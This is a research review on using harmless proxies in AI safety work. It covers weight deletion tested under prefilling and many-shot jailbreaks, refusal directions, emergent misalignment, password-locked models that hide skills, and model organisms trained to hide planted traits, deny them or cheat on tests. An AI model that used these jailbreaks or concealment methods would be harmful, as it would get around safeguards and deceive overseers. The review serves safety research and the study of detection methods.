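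The score is also only an estimate. It is computed for one weight at a time, using a straight-line approximation of the loss near the weight's current value, so the effect of deleting thousands of weights together needs testing.

### What the deletion did

The researchers deleted about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion parameters. They measured the effect under jailbreaks because the models otherwise refuse most harmful requests. One jailbreak was prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues it. The table shows the StrongREJECT harmfulness score (from 0 to 1) with prefilling, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

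| Model | Harmfulness | Trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 → 0.04 | 68% → 64% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.17 → 0.00 | 69% → 65% |

These models could still refuse, and often did even after the attacker had started the harmful answer for them (prefilling). The researchers therefore used a stronger attack that combined prefilling with deleting the weights behind refusal. On AdvBench, the best settings reduced harmfulness under this attack by 92 to 97% in the three main models. The models often produced repetitive nonsense instead of refusing.

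The effect was weaker on requests from another collection, HEx-PHI. Under the combined attack, the deletion lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35, and Qwen2.5 32B still scored 0.46 afterward. Some of what the method identifies may therefore be specific to the collection used to find it. Llama also remained vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which the assistant complies. With 256 of these exchanges, the deletion lowered Llama's score only from 0.43 to 0.24, while the two Qwen models' scores fell to about 0.02 or less.

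The effect depends on which weights are deleted. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect on harmful answers or ordinary abilities. Deleting the next-ranked candidates had some effect, but less than deleting the top ones.

The deletion had a side effect that standard benchmarks missed. The researchers wrote harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to ones that models learn to refuse, such as insider trading. Llama refused 2% of these questions before the deletion and 70% afterwards. Qwen2.5 14B still answered most of them but apologized first in 73% of cases. Similarly, when Diamant and colleagues used unlearning to remove knowledge of hazardous biology, most of the damage was to answers to safe questions on neighboring topics.

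### Harm types and trivia

Orgad and colleagues tested whether different harms share weights. They chose weights using one type of harmful request, deleted them, and tested the model on another type. They removed any request that belonged to both types. For example, when the test was about privacy, they did not use requests for malware that steals personal data to choose the malware weights. Deleting the malware weights greatly reduced hate speech, sexual content and instructions for physical harm. The effect was similarly strong between almost all pairs of harm types.

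The sets of weights for malware and physical harm also overlapped substantially, but the overlap between those for harmful answers and trivia was close to zero. The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights in both sets by the number in at least one. Two sets of 100 weights with 20 in common have an index of 20/180, or 0.11.

Some of that contrast comes from the procedure, which excludes weights used for ordinary tasks and so may exclude weights that harmful answers and trivia share. But the sets for different harms went through the same filter and still overlapped. A more serious problem is that trivia answers are a few words long, while harmful answers are often lists of instructions. Two types of harm may share weights partly because their answers look alike. Instructions for a harmless project would have been a closer comparison than trivia.

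A method like this might be able to isolate any ability, in which case the result would be weak evidence about harm. To check, the researchers applied the same procedure to factual knowledge, using 1,000 trivia questions to choose the weights, but could not isolate it. As they deleted more of these weights, trivia accuracy and the ability to give harmful answers declined together, roughly in a straight line, in all three models.

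The control shows that the method does not automatically separate whatever it targets, but the researchers say that abilities other than producing harmful answers may be separable too. For example, they deleted the weights for recognizing harmful requests from Qwen2.5 14B without much other damage, though the same attempt wrecked Llama. Nobody has tried the method on the skills that serve as harmless proxies, such as multiplication or writing in German.

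### The role of safety training

Orgad and colleagues then compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. For each model, they looked for the largest reduction in harmful answers that lowered trivia accuracy by at most five percentage points. Under prefilling, the reduction was 48% for the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B and 92% for the finished assistant.

The other models complicate this comparison. The pretrained version of Qwen2.5 14B reached 94%, but it refused about half of the harmful requests, so its pretraining data probably included examples of refusal. Mistral 7B's assistant version, which had learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, reached 66%. When the researchers also disabled its refusal, the figure dropped to 12%. Evidently, learning to follow instructions does not by itself produce much separation.

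The best evidence comes from OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies) from several stages of training.

| OLMo checkpoint | Reduction with prefilling | Reduction with refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 37% | – |
| Further pretraining | 46% | – |
| Training on long texts | 70% | – |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
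| Preference training | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

The last column matters most. After fine-tuning on example answers, deleting the weights mainly made the model refuse more, so the benefit shrank once the model could not refuse. After preference training, in which the model learns to favor the better of two answers, deleting the weights damaged the harmful answers themselves. The drop from 83% to 73% in the final stage probably means little, because the two checkpoints reached 94% and 96% when the researchers allowed a ten-point loss on trivia.

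Safety training is a plausible cause, but each checkpoint had also received more training of every other kind. The rise between the second and third rows came before any assistant training, though signs of refusal appeared at the same point. A controlled test would give two copies of a model the same preference training, but with the safety examples removed for one. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they need such an experiment to determine what causes the separation.

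### Knowing and answering

The deletion damaged the models' ability to write harmful answers much more than their knowledge. When prefilling kept them from refusing, the models could still explain why a request was harmful. The average rating of these explanations on a five-point scale fell from 4.6 to 4.2 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5 14B. Llama still recognized every harmful request, but the share of harmless requests that it called harmful rose from 2% to 32%.

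Retraining gives stronger evidence that the knowledge survived. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on only 30 harmful requests and answers, the models regained most of their ability to give harmful answers, including on subjects that so few examples could hardly have taught. Deeb and Roger used the same reasoning in their relearning test for unlearned facts.

Some of the recovery was superficial. For comparison, the researchers retrained intact models in the same way. When they asked for a tool that writes fake business reviews, the intact Llama described the tool's features in detail, while the Llama with deleted weights gave only a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored these answers 0.95 and 0.81, although the second was nearly useless. A judge that rated only how much the answer would help a malicious user tended to give lower scores to the models with deleted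 weights.

### What this suggests about harmless proxies

The separation seems to come from safety training, so it may be missing for a harmless topic that a model has only briefly learned to refuse. This is an inference, because nobody has applied the method to a model that refuses maths. Nikolić and colleagues created their maths refusals with either a system prompt, which changes no weights, or a single pass of fine-tuning on example refusals. The OLMo checkpoint that had learned only from example answers showed little separation once the researchers disabled its refusal. If maths answers still depend on the same weights as everything else the model does, a jailbreak could damage them more or less than it damages harmful answers.

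Researchers could check this on a model trained to refuse maths questions. They would use the maths answers it gives when jailbroken to choose which weights to delete, then test whether its maths gets worse while its other abilities remain. If so, they should repeat the procedure on the model from before it learned to refuse, since maths might depend on separate weights for reasons unrelated to refusal.

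Knowledge may also behave differently from willingness to answer harmful requests, though this too is an inference. The method separated harmful answering but not factual recall, and the model kept its knowledge when it stopped giving harmful answers. If hazardous facts are stored like other facts, a harmless fact from pretraining is a reasonable stand-in for one. That fits the finding that historical dates and WMDP answers came back about equally easily after unlearning. A harmless refusal is a less certain stand-in for a safety refusal, because safety training may have changed how the model handles harmful requests specifically. This argument is limited because Orgad and colleagues tested trivia and did not try to separate hazardous knowledge.

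### Directions for harm and for refusal

Other researchers examine activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt, instead of deleting weights. They average the activations over prompts the model refuses and over prompts it answers, then subtract the second average from the first. The difference is called the refusal direction. Adding it to the activations can make a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it can stop the model from refusing harmful ones. Earlier studies often took this direction to represent harm as well.

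Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. They compared activations for harmful and harmless requests, including ones that the model had wrongly accepted or refused, at two points in the prompt. At the last word of the request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, after the formatting that follows the request, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. A harmless request that the model refused was therefore close to other harmless requests at the first point and to refused requests at the second.

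They then tested whether each direction affects whether the model classifies a request as harmful. They took harmless requests, added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No", even though it makes the model refuse ordinary requests.

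This experiment matters for the maths proxy because it shows that a model can refuse a request without treating it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. A maths-refusing model might be a fair test of those jailbreaks, but it would be a poor test of one that makes a harmful request look innocent, since a maths question has no harm to disguise. This prediction is also an inference, because the model in the study refused harmless requests by mistake, not because researchers had taught it to refuse a particular topic.

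*HARC* (2026) reports that the similarity between the harm and refusal directions varies with depth in the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, they differ most in the late layers. A study that measures only one layer could therefore find them nearly the same or quite different, depending on the layer.

### Whether harmless refusals use the same direction

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest comparison of harmless and safety refusals. Its harmless cases are questions that a model should decline because it cannot know the answer. The paper uses 213 sets of four matched prompts. In a set about finding a phone number, for example, one prompt might name a person who does not exist and another a real private individual. Each of these has a nearly identical partner that the model should answer.

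For each kind of refusal, they computed a direction by subtracting the answered prompts from the refused ones. They compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the layer where the directions were most similar, they overlapped a lot, with a similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models.

Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along the midpoint between them, which sounds more impressive than it is. For two directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of *c*, that share is always

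√((1 + *c*)/2)

With *c* = 0.75 it is 0.94, and even two unrelated directions would give 0.71. The number follows from the cosine similarity, so it adds no further evidence.

In their more useful test, they trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations whether a prompt called for refusal. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy across the six models. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

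| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on unknowable questions | Accuracy on unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowable questions | 95–96% | 58–63% |
| Unsafe requests | 80–86% | 82–86% |

A refusal detector developed on the harmless questions would work almost perfectly on them but barely work on unsafe requests. A detector developed on unsafe requests would work about equally well on both. The directions do overlap, but that doesn't guarantee the transfer from harmless to dangerous cases that a proxy depends on.

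*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal. Several were harmless, such as declining a question with missing information or a request that treats the model as human. The directions for different kinds of refusal typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost unrelated. Yet adding almost any of them made models refuse nearly everything. The refusals differed mainly in style. For example, a direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while one from requests refused for safety reasons produced warnings about harm.

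When a safety direction was removed, refusals of unsafe requests collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts in the harmless categories. This suggests refusals of harmless prompts depend partly on separate mechanisms. However, the removal results are shaky. In another test with a mixed set of prompts, removing the direction computed from core safety requests stopped only 2 to 14% of refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier collapse. Removing a direction computed from all 11 categories together stopped 70 to 87%.

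Neither study looked at a harmless topic that developers had deliberately trained a model to avoid. The political subjects censored in Chinese models are a real case. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) computed a political direction from questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and Tibet, and a safety direction from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In four of five models, the two directions were almost unrelated at nearly every layer. In the fifth, GLM-4-9B, their similarity was 0.93 in the early layers, but it fell to 0.16 when Frank used a broader set of political questions.

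This does not necessarily contradict the large overlap that Son and colleagues found, because the political direction separates sensitive topics from other topics, whether or not the model refuses to discuss them. One of the four models, Yi-1.5-9B, never refused a political question in English. So the result shows that models represent political sensitivity and harm differently, but leaves open whether the resulting refusals use the same mechanism. Removing the political direction stopped political refusals, although most of the models had refused few of the questions to begin with. It also made Qwen3-8B describe the wrong event in 39% of its answers, for instance replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor.

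Small samples make all of these comparisons less reliable. Frank first estimated the similarity in Yi-1.5-9B at 0.83 using eight pairs of safety prompts, but the estimate fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs, while Joad and colleagues used 32 prompts of each kind to estimate each direction.

Harmless and unsafe requests probably lead to refusal by partly different routes that share much of the final step. Teaching a model to refuse maths may therefore produce realistic refusals with an unrealistic cause. How realistic they are would depend on the training, and researchers can easily measure this directly by computing the direction for taught maths refusals and comparing it with the safety direction in the same model.

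### Shared parts in emergent misalignment

Orgad and colleagues also used their method on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples of bad medical, financial or sports advice and had it answer 1,000 more questions from the same field. They used those answers to choose which weights to delete from the original model, then fine-tuned that model on the bad advice after deleting them.

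The model learned to give the bad advice about as well as before, but it misbehaved less on other subjects. Deleting weights chosen from one field often helped even when the training came from another. Deleting the weights for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by a smaller amount. This supports the view that helping with harmful requests and developing a generally bad character are different problems, so results from a proxy for one could easily be wrong for the other.

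Haseeb and Tahir also found shared parts, in this case among attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. For each of the three copies of a small model that they had trained on bad advice, they ranked 368 heads by how much each one pushed the original model's activations toward misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Random rankings would produce about 0.001 such heads on average, though heads near the layer they measured may rank high for other reasons.

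They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. The table shows how often the copies gave misaligned answers.

| Training data | All heads intact | Top five replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

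Replacing the heads did not make the answers less coherent. The heads were also partly interchangeable. Moving the output of the three shared heads from one copy to another restored 59 to 119% of their original effect on which answers the model preferred. The same replacement barely affected a model trained on good medical advice. The evidence is thin because the test used only nine prompts, and the answer pairs used to find the heads all came from the medical copy.

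All the training data in these two studies was harmful advice in a similar format, so the model may use some of the same parts for each topic because of the format. Neither study included false trivia or absurd answers to maths problems, which can also cause emergent misalignment. Deleting the weights chosen using bad medical advice and then training on absurd maths answers would show whether this harmless data works through the same parts. If the deletion reduced misalignment as much as it does with medical training, absurd maths answers would be a much better proxy for harmful advice than their subject suggests.

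### A conflicting account from causal mediation

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, reached different conclusions about where harmful behavior arises. They used pairs of prompts that differ by a few words, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. They ran the model on the harmful prompt, replaced the activations in one part with those from the harmless prompt, and measured how far the prediction for the next word moved. The effect of that part is

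effect = |*P*(harmful) − *P*(harmless)| − |*P*(swapped) − *P*(harmless)|

Each *P* is the set of probabilities for the next word, and the bars stand for the total difference between two such sets. If the difference is 1.60 before the swap and 1.35 after it, the effect is 0.25. A positive effect means the swap made the model respond more as it would to the harmless prompt.

The largest positive effects came from the late layers, mostly from the blocks that process each word's information separately. Attention usually contributed little, and swapping the final layer had a negative effect. Ganguli and Moraffah propose that late layers produce both the harmful content and a warning signal, and that a few units in the final layer act as a gate that either lets the content through or makes the model refuse.

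Orgad and colleagues also describe refusal as a gate, but place it well before the final layer. They looked for the shortest run of layers in which deleting the refusal weights worked as well as deleting them everywhere. That run was 5 of 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, 6 of 48 in Qwen2.5 14B and 7 of 64 in Qwen2.5 32B. The weights for harmful answers were much more spread out. In Llama the shortest run that worked was half the layers, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough.

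The weight-deletion results are more convincing on this point because they are based on whole answers. Ganguli and Moraffah measured only the first word after the prompt, and four of their six models had no assistant training, so those four had little refusal behavior to locate. In their worked example, the most likely next word after the bomb request was "calor", which begins neither a refusal nor a tutorial. Late layers turn a model's internal state into a choice of words, so a change from "cake" to "book" might show up there as strongly as a change from "bomb" to "book". Their experiments compared only harmful prompts with harmless ones. Swapping two harmless prompts would show how much of the effect is related to harm.

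The models in all this work are small. Ganguli and Moraffah used models with one to seven billion parameters, and the largest in the weight-deletion experiments had 32 billion. Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful answers at all in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, could do so only with a significant tradeoff at 7 billion, and had the most success at 14 and 32 billion. If the trend continues, the difference between harmless and harmful content would be greater in the larger models that developers most need to protect, but no one has run the experiment on them.

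Both studies also chose their weights or activations using AdvBench, whose requests are blunt and obviously harmful. A person seeking help with a weapon might instead ask a series of technical questions that look like ordinary chemistry. If the model answers those with the weights it uses for chemistry homework, harmless chemistry questions would be the better proxy.

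## Model organisms with harmless quirks

Methods that read a model's weights or activations could help developers find hidden traits that nobody intended. To test these methods, researchers need models whose hidden traits they already know, so they build model organisms, often with a harmless quirk that stands in for something like deception.

Researchers usually start with a model already trained as an assistant. They fine-tune it on conversations that show the quirk, or on invented documents that describe it, and check that the quirk appears when it should. Some also train the model to deny having a quirk. An investigator, often another AI model, then questions the model organism, applies the detection method being tested, and guesses the quirk without having been told what it is. The researchers can check the guess because they planted the quirk themselves.

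A correct guess means little if the investigator would have said the same about a normal model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested ten attacks meant to make a model reveal a hidden behavior, such as prefilling its answer, on both organisms and matched control models that lacked the behavior. Another model then judged whether a neutral auditor would conclude that the behavior was present, and answered yes about equally often for both groups. Without the controls, the attacks would have looked like successful detection methods.

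### Worst-case, natural and constructed organisms

Francis Rhys Ward's *three types of model organism* sorts organisms by what researchers want to learn from them.

| Type | How researchers make it | What they hope to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Make the safety problem as hard as possible | A safety method that works here will also work on a real model |
| Natural | Make a plausible change to a realistic training process | This kind of failure can arise in practice |
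| Constructed | Train directly for the trait of interest | Real models with this trait will behave in a similar way |

A worst-case organism has to be hard to catch, even if it isn't realistic. A constructed organism can be easy to catch, but it has to behave like the dangerous model it stands in for. Ward suggests building several constructed organisms in independent ways and trusting the behaviors they share. His example of a natural organism is emergent misalignment. Experiments show that this failure is possible, but not how often ordinary training will cause it.

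A harmless quirk fits only the worst-case type of model organism well. A model's fondness for Italian food can't show how a deceptive model behaves, and nobody worries that training will produce such a fondness by accident. It can support the argument that a method able to find this preference should also be able to find a dangerous goal, but only if the preference is at least as hard to find. The commenter who objected that researchers often only hope this is true also wrote that organisms can demonstrate that a failure exists, but can never prove that one does not. An organism whose quirk is hard enough to find could still justify more confidence in a method without proving that no failure exists. But the objection that researchers are only hoping is fair for any organism whose difficulty nobody has checked.

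### Skills hidden behind a password

Password-locked models use a harmless trait as a bound in this way. They stand in for a model that has a hazardous ability but performs badly when developers test for it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid ordinary skills instead, including programming, maths and answering exam questions. They trained each model to imitate strong answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. Then they tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

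For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the skill, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Examples from one subject also unlocked other subjects, even when each subject had its own password. Examples from a weaker model recovered only part of the skill. Rewarding the model for correct answers often worked too, but it did poorly when the locked model rarely produced a correct answer.

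A skill hidden by a password could be harder or easier to recover than one that a model hides for its own reasons. An unknown password is almost impossible to guess, which makes recovery harder. But the training that locked the model also taught it to give excellent answers when the password was present, and Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this may leave the skill unusually easy to bring out. They also point out that the locked model may follow a simple rule about the password, whereas a real model might hide a skill for more complicated reasons.

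The timing of the training also matters. In a toy task with models of 18 million parameters, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning. Similarly, two methods could almost completely remove the invented birthdays that fine-tuning had added.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that skills hidden in password-locked models are easy to elicit, so success on these models is weak evidence about more capable ones. The problem comes from how researchers hide the skill, so it would remain even if the skill were dangerous.

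### Traces that fine-tuning leaves behind

Organisms with planted quirks may also be too easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Six played a game of giving hints about a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The other six had been trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice.

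The researchers ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the quirk. At each of the first five tokens, they computed

difference = activation in the organism − activation in the original model

They took these activations from the middle layer, averaged the difference over all the texts, and interpreted the result in two ways. One technique translates the averaged difference into the words it most resembles, which for the cat lover included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The other adds a multiple of it to the organism's activations while the organism writes, which pushes the output toward text like its training data. A request for a joke might then produce something about cake recipes.

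An AI investigator used this evidence to try to work out what each organism had been trained on. A grader scored the investigator's description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 usually meant the investigator had found the general subject, and a 4 or 5 required specific details.

| What the investigator had | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
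| Traces and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions, no traces | 39% | 1% |

The 91% is impressive, but it mostly measures whether investigators found the right topic. An investigator could score 2 on the cake organism by identifying baking without finding any of the false facts.

Both harmless and harmful organisms left traces. For three of the six organisms trained on harmful advice, the investigator could reliably notice bad training data or odd behavior from the traces alone. But the researchers graded each type of organism by different rules, so the scores can't show whether harmful training is easier to detect.

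Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, the model can reduce its error by always representing baking, even when the text is about something else. To test this, they replaced the part of the organism's activations that lay along the difference with the corresponding part from the original model. Three organisms built from small models then got worse at predicting their training texts, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary web text, as would be expected from overfitting.

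Training on a broad range of conversations left little or no trace of this kind. That is a serious problem for anyone using these organisms as a worst case, because a detection method that relies on the traces may find nothing in a model that picked up a dangerous trait during ordinary post-training.

The researchers reduced the traces by mixing unrelated web text into the training data. With 40,000 documents about the false facts, adding 4,000 unrelated ones made a large difference. After they added 40,000, the investigator's average score was no higher than 2 in any setting. But the models also learned the false facts less firmly, especially a small Llama model, so some of the improvement in hiding the quirk may have come from weakening it.

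### The Model Organism Lottery

A quirk that appears in most answers is easier to find than one that appears in a few, so a fair comparison of training methods has to keep the frequency the same. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, did this for three harmless quirks:

- The model believes eight false facts about baking cakes.
- It favors Italian dishes when the conversation is about food.
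- It mentions submarines when the conversation is about the military.

The researchers trained each quirk into models in seven ways. In six, they fine-tuned a finished model on example answers, on documents, or on pairs of answers in which the preferred one showed the quirk. They used each kind of data both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, which they call integrated training, was more realistic. They repeated the preference-training stage of OLMo 2's post-training with some of the data changed to include the quirk. They could do this because OLMo 2's developers have published its training data.

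They made 61 organisms from two models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about one billion parameters. They then made 96 more by distillation, training a clean model on answers from a model that had the quirk. The two models always came from different families, because a model trained on output from its own family can pick up traits through hidden signals in that output.

#### Matching the organisms

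The researchers measured how often each organism showed its quirk on prompts that should bring it out. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until nearly all versions of a quirk showed it at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated version's. The exceptions were the OLMo cake organisms trained on documents, which showed the quirk slightly less often. The researchers matched each copy to its teacher separately.

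The researchers also checked that the quirks stayed hidden the rest of the time. On unrelated prompts, the directly trained organisms showed their quirk in 0.14% of answers on average, and none did so in more than 1%. An investigator who saw only ordinary answers could rarely guess the quirk. The main exceptions were the OLMo submarine organisms trained on documents, so the researchers left all document-trained submarine organisms out of the main results.

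#### How much detection varied

They tested four detection methods. The first was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second was the steering technique that Minder and colleagues had used. The other two, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, translate activations into likely words.

The table shows how often an investigator identified the quirk from the oracle's answers. The oracle received activations only from prompts unrelated to the quirk.

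| How researchers made the organism | Average success |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods together | 41.1% |
| Integrated training | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a model trained on example answers | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a model with later preference training | 6.0% |
| Distillation from a model with integrated training | 4.8% |

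The same oracle appears more than eight times as effective in the first row as in the last, although the quirks are the same. Among the directly trained organisms, the integrated ones were almost always the hardest or second hardest to detect with the oracle and with steering. The logit lens gave a different result for the Italian food quirk. The other training methods had no consistent order, and the method that hid a quirk best in one case could hide it poorly in another.

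Distillation from a preference-trained model hid the quirks about as well as integrated training, or better, and used far fewer resources. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary organisms are easy to detect partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A distilled model is trained on its teacher's normal answers, which may not have that style. In the unlearning experiments by Lee and colleagues, distillation similarly passed on a model's visible behavior but not everything else stored in its parameters.

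#### Why unrelated data didn't reliably help

Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the oracle on OLMo, it made the quirk clearly harder to detect in two, clearly easier in two, and about as easy in four. Minder and colleagues had found a reliable benefit from far less unrelated data. One likely reason is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the frequency of the quirk constant, while in the earlier experiments the false facts became weaker as the share of unrelated data grew. But the earlier experiments covered only documents about false facts and used different models, so frequency may not be the whole explanation.

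When the researchers generated new training data for the submarine quirk and matched the frequency again, the new model organisms were usually harder to detect. Changing the base model sometimes changed which training methods made a quirk hardest to detect. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the cake quirk, which was already hard to detect.

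The best results generally required comparing the organism with the model it came from. This is easy with a planted quirk, but the developer of a new model may have no similar model that is known to lack the trait. Some of the success on organisms may therefore depend on evidence that investigators would not have in a real case.

All three quirks were harmless and all the models were small, so this study can't show whether harmful traits are easier or harder to detect. It does show why comparing separate studies won't answer that question. If one team easily detects a preference for Italian food and another fails to detect a secret loyalty, the difference could come entirely from how each team trained its models.

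### Checking that an organism is sound

An organism may also be hard to investigate because training damaged it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose checking every organism against the original model in three respects. It should show the planted behavior when it is supposed to and not otherwise, and it should keep its general knowledge and conversational ability. Its reasoning and activations should look normal on unrelated tasks.

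They give ways to measure the last requirement. For reasoning, another model reads solutions to maths problems and tries to tell whether the organism or the original model wrote them. An accuracy near 50% means it does no better than guessing. For activations, they use the traces described by Minder and colleagues and count how many of the resulting words relate to the quirk; the count should ideally be zero.

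Wang, Bau and Wallace reviewed 11 earlier projects. All of them had measured how often the planted behavior appeared, but none had fully reported general conversational ability. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* raised a similar concern earlier in 2026, and many released model organisms follow instructions less well than the models they were made from.

They then tested 19 of the directly trained organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*. Two cake organisms each showed their quirk 71% of the time, but one kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation. Across the 19, the logit lens worked better on organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). So an organism may seem like a difficult test partly because it is broken. This might also apply to the distilled copies, which were not among the 19. All but one of the copies had passed a basic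 coherence check, but that check wouldn't catch a moderate loss of ability.

Wang, Bau and Wallace also built a new set of organisms with harmful traits. Each was a medical model with one planted bias: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, recommending aggressive treatment for younger patients, or choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Preference training damaged the models' medical knowledge less than fine-tuning on example answers did. They reduced the damage further by averaging the parameters of the organism and the original model:

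θ(merged) = (1 − *q*)θ(original) + *q*θ(organism)

Setting *q* = 1 gives the organism, and *q* = 0 gives the original model. In one organism with the age bias, the bias was as common at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1, but too weak at 0.6. Moving toward the original model raised medical accuracy from 82% to as much as 97% of its original level. A small move in that direction may therefore repair some damage without weakening the planted trait much.

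They advise against mixing ordinary conversations into the training data without a specific reason, whereas Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible. In the medical organisms, mixing made the reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons. For example, organisms trained with one set of conversations used bulleted lists in 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The medical organisms had almost no readable traces before mixing, so mixing could bring little benefit. The two recommendations are compatible if researchers first check whether an organism has traces and add unrelated data only when it does.

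A high score on these checks does not guarantee that an organism is a good test. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the race bias in organisms with better medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias in organisms with better conversational ability. Wang, Bau and Wallace also warn that researchers could train organisms to score well on these measures without making the organisms more realistic.

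### Harmless and harmful traits in one collection

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the best available starting point for comparing harmless and harmful traits. It has 56 organisms covering 14 traits, built from Llama 3.3 70B, a far larger model than those in *The Model Organism Lottery*. Some traits are harmless, such as becoming increasingly peppy during a conversation or defending the dignity of inanimate objects. Others could do real damage, such as secretly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or writing reward functions that an AI system can exploit.

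The researchers planted each trait using either example conversations or documents. They then trained the organisms not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or those examples plus a penalty for confessing. This gives four versions of every trait.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation. Averaged over all the tools it tried, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on organisms trained with documents and the first kind of concealment training, and 22.2% of the time on those trained with conversations and the second kind. Both groups had the same traits, so the way an organism is trained affects how often its trait is found in larger models too. In the harder group, no tool improved on ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points.

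Sheshadri and colleagues report results for each trait but do not compare the harmless traits with the harmful ones, and the cases they describe don't suggest a simple divide between the two. Ordinary questioning reliably revealed constant flattery and attempts to make users emotionally attached, since both appeared in normal answers. The investigator had more trouble with traits that appear only in certain situations. In one version of the organism that opposes AI regulation, it found the trait in 1 of 16 attempts with questions alone, but in 15 of 16 with a tool that tried many openings for the model's answers.

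Some traits were hard to identify even when the evidence was available. Summaries of test conversations directly described the increasingly peppy model's growing enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. A tool pointed toward competitive programming for a model that cheats on programming tests, but the investigator still didn't ask the right questions. Only the first of these traits is harmless. So far, how often a trait appears and how easy it is to guess seem to affect whether it is identified more than its harmfulness does.

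Grouping the published results by harm would allow only a rough comparison, because the researchers did not match how often the traits appear. Several of the harmful traits are subtle or limited to certain topics, while flattery affects almost every answer, so harmful traits might look harder to detect for that reason alone. There are also only 14 traits to divide into two groups.

Harmful traits also differ in how easily investigators can identify them. Using the medical organisms, Wang, Bau and Wallace found that investigators identified the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily, although all three biases had a similar form and were in the same base model. Comparing one harmless trait with one harmful trait would therefore be unreliable.

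Harmful organisms are also difficult to share. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that responds to racist prompts with sexist content and another that romantically manipulates emotionally vulnerable users. The researchers built them to test a detection method, but did not release the harmful models or the training examples that showed the behavior. Other teams can't use those models to check whether results from harmless organisms carry over.

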